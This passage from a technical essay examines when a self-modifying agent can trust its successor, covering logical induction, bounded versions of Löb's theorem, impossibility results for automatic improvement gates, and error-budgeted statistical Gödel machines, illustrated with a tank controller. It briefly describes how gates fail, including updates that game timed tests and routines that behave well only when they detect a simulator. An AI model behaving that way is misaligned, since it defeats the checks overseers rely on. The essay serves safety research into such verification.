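Logical induction seems a natural way to remove the unrealistic demands on the agent's knowledge, but *Understanding Trust* identifies two obstacles. UDT acts on its original probabilities, and an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The engineers would want an agent that acts as if it had updated on what it has since learned, unless its payoff depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. Nobody has yet stated this requirement properly for facts that an agent learns by calculation.

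The other obstacle is that UDT needs a probability for each possible observation, and for an agent that learns by thinking, each day's observation is its entire list of prices. A sentence that describes the whole list is longer than any sentence on it, so the list cannot include it. Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction assigns prices to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on evidence. However, its conditions also allow a useless solution in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, and so gives probability 0 to every change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues conclude that the long sentences need further conditions.

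*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the strongest assumption. If the agent undervalues its own later choice by at most ε, the proof still works, and self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most the same ε. The note then replaces the ideal agent with a boundedly rational inductive agent, a design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) that learns by testing hypotheses about which actions earn which rewards. Under further conditions on how well its estimates track those rewards, the apparent advantage of self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to 0.

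An average mistake rate that tends to 0 is weak protection for a tank. If an agent made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made 1,000 mistakes after a million rounds, an average of one per thousand rounds. The average would keep falling towards 0 while the number of mistakes grew without limit.

The note also keeps the assumption that the agent's choice at one observation is no evidence about its choice at another. Without it, the agent could rank the worse of two options higher. Suppose option X is worth 0.9 if the agent's other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while option Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same cases. X is better in both cases. But if choosing X is a sign that the other choice will be bad, and choosing Y is a sign that it will be good, then X appears to be worth 0.2 and Y 0.8.

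The note gives two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can settle for a solution that may not be the best overall, if it can verify a weaker condition on its options. Or it can be required to explore its environment, which secures the best result without assuming anything about how the values are arranged. In a chemical plant, exploring means trying commands whose effects are still unknown, which the core exists to prevent.

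### When should one inductor trust another?

Demski has since moved away from perfecting updateless decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, his current project uses two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. This is closer to the engineers' situation than self-trust is, because the people who must accept a successor do not reason as it does. The self-trust theorem does not cover this case.

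In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the Löbian approach to tiling, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski would also rather prove properties of a whole system than prove a safety predicate for every action. That preference makes sense for a general-purpose agent, whose good behavior nobody can sum up in one formula. The tank does have such a formula, and its owners would trade a guarantee about every command for one about averages.

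Another line of work tries to build self-trust into estimates without a market. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic estimators in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments that fall short of proof, and returns a best guess, which further arguments may change. For example, it might treat two events as independent until an argument shows a connection between them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates what its estimate would be after more arguments, the result should equal its current estimate.

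A logical inductor achieves something close to this in the limit, but the principle would hold exactly for each estimate. The researchers behind heuristic estimators think that Löb's theorem may not apply to them. One reason to agree is that an estimator never has to accept that a good argument for φ makes φ true. But neither paper gives a general estimator with the desired properties. If someone found one, a core could use it to judge how likely a successor is to keep the pressure within L. The engineers would still have to decide what chance of a burst to accept.

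## Whether finite resources or statistical tests remove the obstacle

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real core has limited memory and must reject proofs too long for it to read. An engineer might therefore hope that the theorem doesn't apply to real machines.

Let Pf(n, φ) be the statement that φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols. To approve a successor that accepts proofs of up to k symbols, a core needs only a limited version of statement (3):

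(3k) For every command c, if Pf(k, Safe(c)), then Safe(c).

For any specific k, T proves this. Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, and small reflection, the fact about specific proofs from the first section, covers each of them. A length limit therefore removes the outright impossibility. But the parent core has a length limit too, and the number of texts to check grows exponentially with k, so a proof of this kind would be too long for any core to read.

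### Critch's bounded theorem

Proving a claim for all k at once and then inserting the value one needs saves space, because the insertion adds only about log k symbols. This doesn't work for (3k), because every proof has some length, so (3k) for all k is just (3). The engineers could ask for less, such as requiring only that proofs up to a certain length are right about the first k ticks, but Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this also fails. Let p(k) be any statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

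If T proves "for every k, if Pf(f(k), p(k)), then p(k)", then for some number k̂, T proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".

The theorem has three conditions:

- T can represent every computable function, can write the number k in about log k symbols, and allows abbreviations within a proof.
- A function E limits the cost of self-checking: if φ has a proof of n symbols, T can prove that fact in E(n) symbols.
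- f(k) grows faster than E(C · log k) for every constant C.

Critch expects E to be roughly linear in systems designed for easy checking, so f needs to grow only a little faster than log k.

The command d sends the pressure past L at tick 40. Let p(k) be the statement "under d, the pressure stays within L for the first k ticks". Suppose T proved, for all k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. T would then prove p(k) for every large enough k. But T also refutes p(k) for every k from 40 on, so it would be inconsistent. With a linear E, the argument holds even if f(k) is the square of log k, which allows only a million symbols for a claim about 2^1000 ticks.

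Critch's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose g(k) larger than any multiple of log k, but small enough that g(k) + E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Let B(k) be equivalent to "if Pf(g(k), B(k)), then p(k)".
2. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can prove that it does in E(g(k)) symbols. Together these give a proof of p(k) that is shorter than f(k) symbols once k is large.
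3. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) follows. So if Pf(g(k), B(k)), then p(k), and this is B(k) itself.
4. Steps 1 to 3 form one proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Inserting a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, so B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
5. By step 3, p(k) holds.

Critch used the theorem to show that two programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program reads the other's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. For large k, both searches succeed, which is surprising because neither program moves first. The theorem applies because a short enough proof that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate. The same argument does not help a core trust its successor d, because a proof of Safe(d) would not make d safe.

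In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption about E, the weakest part of the argument, with a theorem. They fix a concrete system, PA with two extra constants for a program's possible actions, and prove that E, the overhead of self-checking, is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This is far more than linear, but it is enough because the argument only checks proofs whose length is a power of log k. They verified the result in Lean, and this step took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

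Neither version gives the value of k̂. The 16th power of log k exceeds k until k reaches about 2^108, and no machine could read a proof that long, though the true threshold may be much lower. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the exact overhead as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate. So an engineer could still object that real cores operate below the threshold.

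### What it costs to trust proofs of limited length

A more direct argument needs no large threshold. It uses a sentence that Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes as meaning "I do not have a T-proof of length ≤ n". The tank version, which is not in Pudlák's paper, is a routine r that searches all texts of up to k symbols for a proof of Safe(r). If r finds one, it opens the inlet fully. Otherwise it leaves the inlet shut.

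Suppose T proves (3k) in m symbols. If Safe(r) had a proof of at most k symbols, r would be safe by (3k), but it would also find the proof and burst the tank. So there is no such proof, and r is safe. This reasoning is a proof of Safe(r), and its length is m symbols plus a small overhead for describing r and writing k. If that length were k or less, r would find this proof and burst the tank, and T would be inconsistent. Any proof of (3k) therefore needs at least k symbols, minus the overhead, so a core cannot approve a successor with a noticeably higher limit than its own.

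However, proofs of this kind can be much shorter than an exhaustive check. In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked how many symbols T needs to prove that no T-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. He showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0, and Pudlák later found polynomial-length proofs for a wide class of theories that includes PA and ZF. The usual consistency proof requires a definition of truth for all sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. But PA can define truth for sentences of at most n symbols, and a proof of n symbols contains no longer sentences. PA can then show that every line of such a proof is true, which also gives (3k). According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), an algorithm can write out the consistency proofs in polynomial time.

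Friedman's lower bound also implies Gödel's second theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out. If T proved that it had no contradiction of any length, substituting a specific n would give a proof of that case in about log n symbols. For large n, this is fewer than the n^ε symbols that Friedman's bound requires.

With these methods, the reading limit shrinks quickly along a chain of cores. Suppose that proving (3k) takes 10k symbols. A core that can read 10^12 symbols could then approve a successor that reads 10^11, and after nine upgrades the limit would be 1,000. If the proof took k² symbols, the limit would fall to 1,000 after only two upgrades. Stepping down from T+1000 allows far more upgrades. A core that reasons in T + Con(T) can prove (3k) for any k in about log k symbols, because it only has to insert k into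 a general theorem.

Finite limits may also allow a successor to use a stronger theory. Over a fixed number of ticks, consistency up to a suitable length is enough for safety, because a burst within that time would give a contradiction of limited length. For each n, T can prove that T + Con(T) has no contradiction of at most n symbols. Pudlák conjectures that these proofs are longer than any polynomial in n, and proving this would also prove P ≠ NP. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) also contrasts short proofs about a theory's own consistency with proofs about the next theory, which are probably long. But *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs that PA plus slow consistency has no contradiction of at most n symbols. A core in PA could therefore use proofs of manageable length to approve a successor that takes the small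 step described earlier, for a fixed period and with a limit on the length of the successor's proofs.

Such a proof may not reassure a skeptic who trusts only a theory weaker than PA. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) notes that, if conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof this skeptic accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

### Judging updates without proofs

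Most developers of self-improving systems do not use proofs. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmarks. This raises the question of how reliable any automatic judge could be, whatever evidence it uses.

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their gate compares a current program p with a proposed replacement q. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only replacements with a higher score, and complete if it accepts every such replacement. Either property alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

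The self-referring candidate in their proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own source code. Let p be a program that outputs 0. The candidate q runs the gate on (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects q, so the gate is wrong either way. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and can take at least two different values.

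Moser and colleagues show that a searcher must sometimes fail even if it only has to find one improvement rather than judge every candidate. The searcher can read the source code of the program that generates the candidates, and it must return an improvement if the list contains one. The generator can put a special candidate first and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. This candidate runs the searcher on the generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. It is therefore a failure if the searcher picks it and the only improvement in the list if the searcher doesn't, so the searcher is wrong in both cases.

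Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either. If a gate errs with probability at most 1/3 on every input, a deterministic program can simulate every outcome of its coin flips and take the more likely answer. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a planner can learn about the gate from its decisions. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

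This limit comes from undecidability, and it does not undermine a core that checks proofs, because such a core is not meant to be complete. Moser and colleagues point out that the core must miss infinitely many improvements, since a program can list everything the core would accept but no program can list all the improvements. Löb's theorem sets a different limit, on what the core can prove about another core that uses the same theory. An oracle for the halting problem would let a gate score every ordinary program correctly, but it would not remove this second limit. A core that added the oracle's answers to its axioms still could not prove that its own theorems are true, because Löb's theorem also holds for that kind of provability.

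The undecidability disappears if the gate measures only what happens within a fixed time. Moser and colleagues prove that a searcher can then succeed by brute force, given limits on the number of proposals, the time to generate each one and the time to run it. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because running the searcher would take longer than the candidate is allowed, so it would time out and score 0.

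The searcher's guarantee, however, covers only the timed score. Suppose a controller handles ten kinds of emergency correctly, but always too slowly for the test. An update makes it fast enough in one emergency and useless in another. The test score rises from 0 to 1, so the gate accepts the update. After five such updates, the controller passes five tests but can handle only five emergencies instead of ten. Moser and colleagues prove that such chains exist for any number of updates, without self-reference or a hostile planner. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

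### A budget for mistakes

Real tests use samples, so some bad updates will pass by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless update, 100 independent tests of useless updates have a 99.4% chance of passing at least one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) controls this risk over the whole series of updates.

The engineers first choose a score between 0 and 1 and a distribution of test cases. The utility U of a system is its average score on that distribution. For each proposed update, the gate then takes these steps:

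1. It fixes the candidate, the current system and the test, and reserves an error probability α_k for attempt number k.
2. It draws fresh test cases and compares the two systems on them.
3. It adopts the candidate only if the result would have a probability of at most α_k if the candidate were no better.
4. It counts α_k as spent whether or not the candidate passes.

If the α_k add up to at most δ, the chance of ever adopting an update that does not raise U is at most δ. The proof adds up the chances of error on each attempt. The planner may use all earlier results to choose each candidate, as long as the new test remains valid given those results.

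One suitable choice is α_k = δ/(k(k+1)). With δ = 5%, the first three attempts get 2.5%, about 0.83% and about 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts there are. Later attempts need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for one simple test. Under that condition, about 236,000 paired comparisons are enough to detect an improvement of 0.01 with 90% probability on the first attempt, and about 503,000 are enough on the hundredth.

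Wu and colleagues' experiments show that this protection can be expensive:

| Experiment | Result with the error budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated runs that adjust a numerical integration routine, at the looser of two accuracy standards | No run adopted a non-improving update, and the final success rate was 77.66%. | A quick screening test made such a mistake in 76.5% of runs and reached 75.82%, with about a ninth of the evaluations. A separate 5% test for each update made no mistakes and cost slightly less than the budget. |
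| Four artificial settings, with 2,000 runs each | 0.15–0.20% of runs contained a mistake. | With separate 5% tests, 3.35–3.95% did, but final utility was higher and testing cost less. |
| Two proposed updates to an image classifier | The gate accepted the first, which gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 paired samples, and rejected the second. | The second had gained 0.43 points in development but lost 0.016 in the new test. |

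In the artificial settings, nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were updates with no effect, so preventing them avoided little harm. At the stricter accuracy standard in the first experiment, even the screening test made no mistakes. The classifier run shows that the procedure works on a real learning system, but because it had only two attempts, it provides little evidence about long series.

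The budget can also stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each attempt has bounded strength and the α_k have a finite sum, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. An endless series of upgrades therefore needs tests that keep getting stronger or a valid way to reuse evidence.

### What the tests leave out

The guarantee concerns average performance on the chosen distribution. Suppose U is the share of simulated days on which the tank stays within its limit. A gate that never made mistakes would accept an update that raises U from 99% to 99.9%, but the tank would still exceed its limit on about one day in a thousand. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound rare catastrophic losses. The result also assumes that the sampling model stays valid. A routine that opens the inlet after ten years passes every one-day test, and so does one that behaves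 well only when it detects the simulator.

In Wu and colleagues' design, candidates cannot change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. A new gate needs a separate argument that its tests are valid. Engineers could in principle prove in T that the new gate follows the same statistical rule and continues the same budget. Löb's theorem would not prevent this, because the proof relies on facts about sampling and need not assume that T's theorems are true. Statistical gates can therefore approve one another without losing logical strength, but the conclusion they pass on is about U, while the tank's owners want one about every future tick.

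The owners can use both methods if the core still requires a proof of safety before every command. They can then use tests to choose the planner that finds good commands fastest or wastes the least energy, and a mistaken upgrade makes the plant less efficient without risking a breach of the pressure limit.
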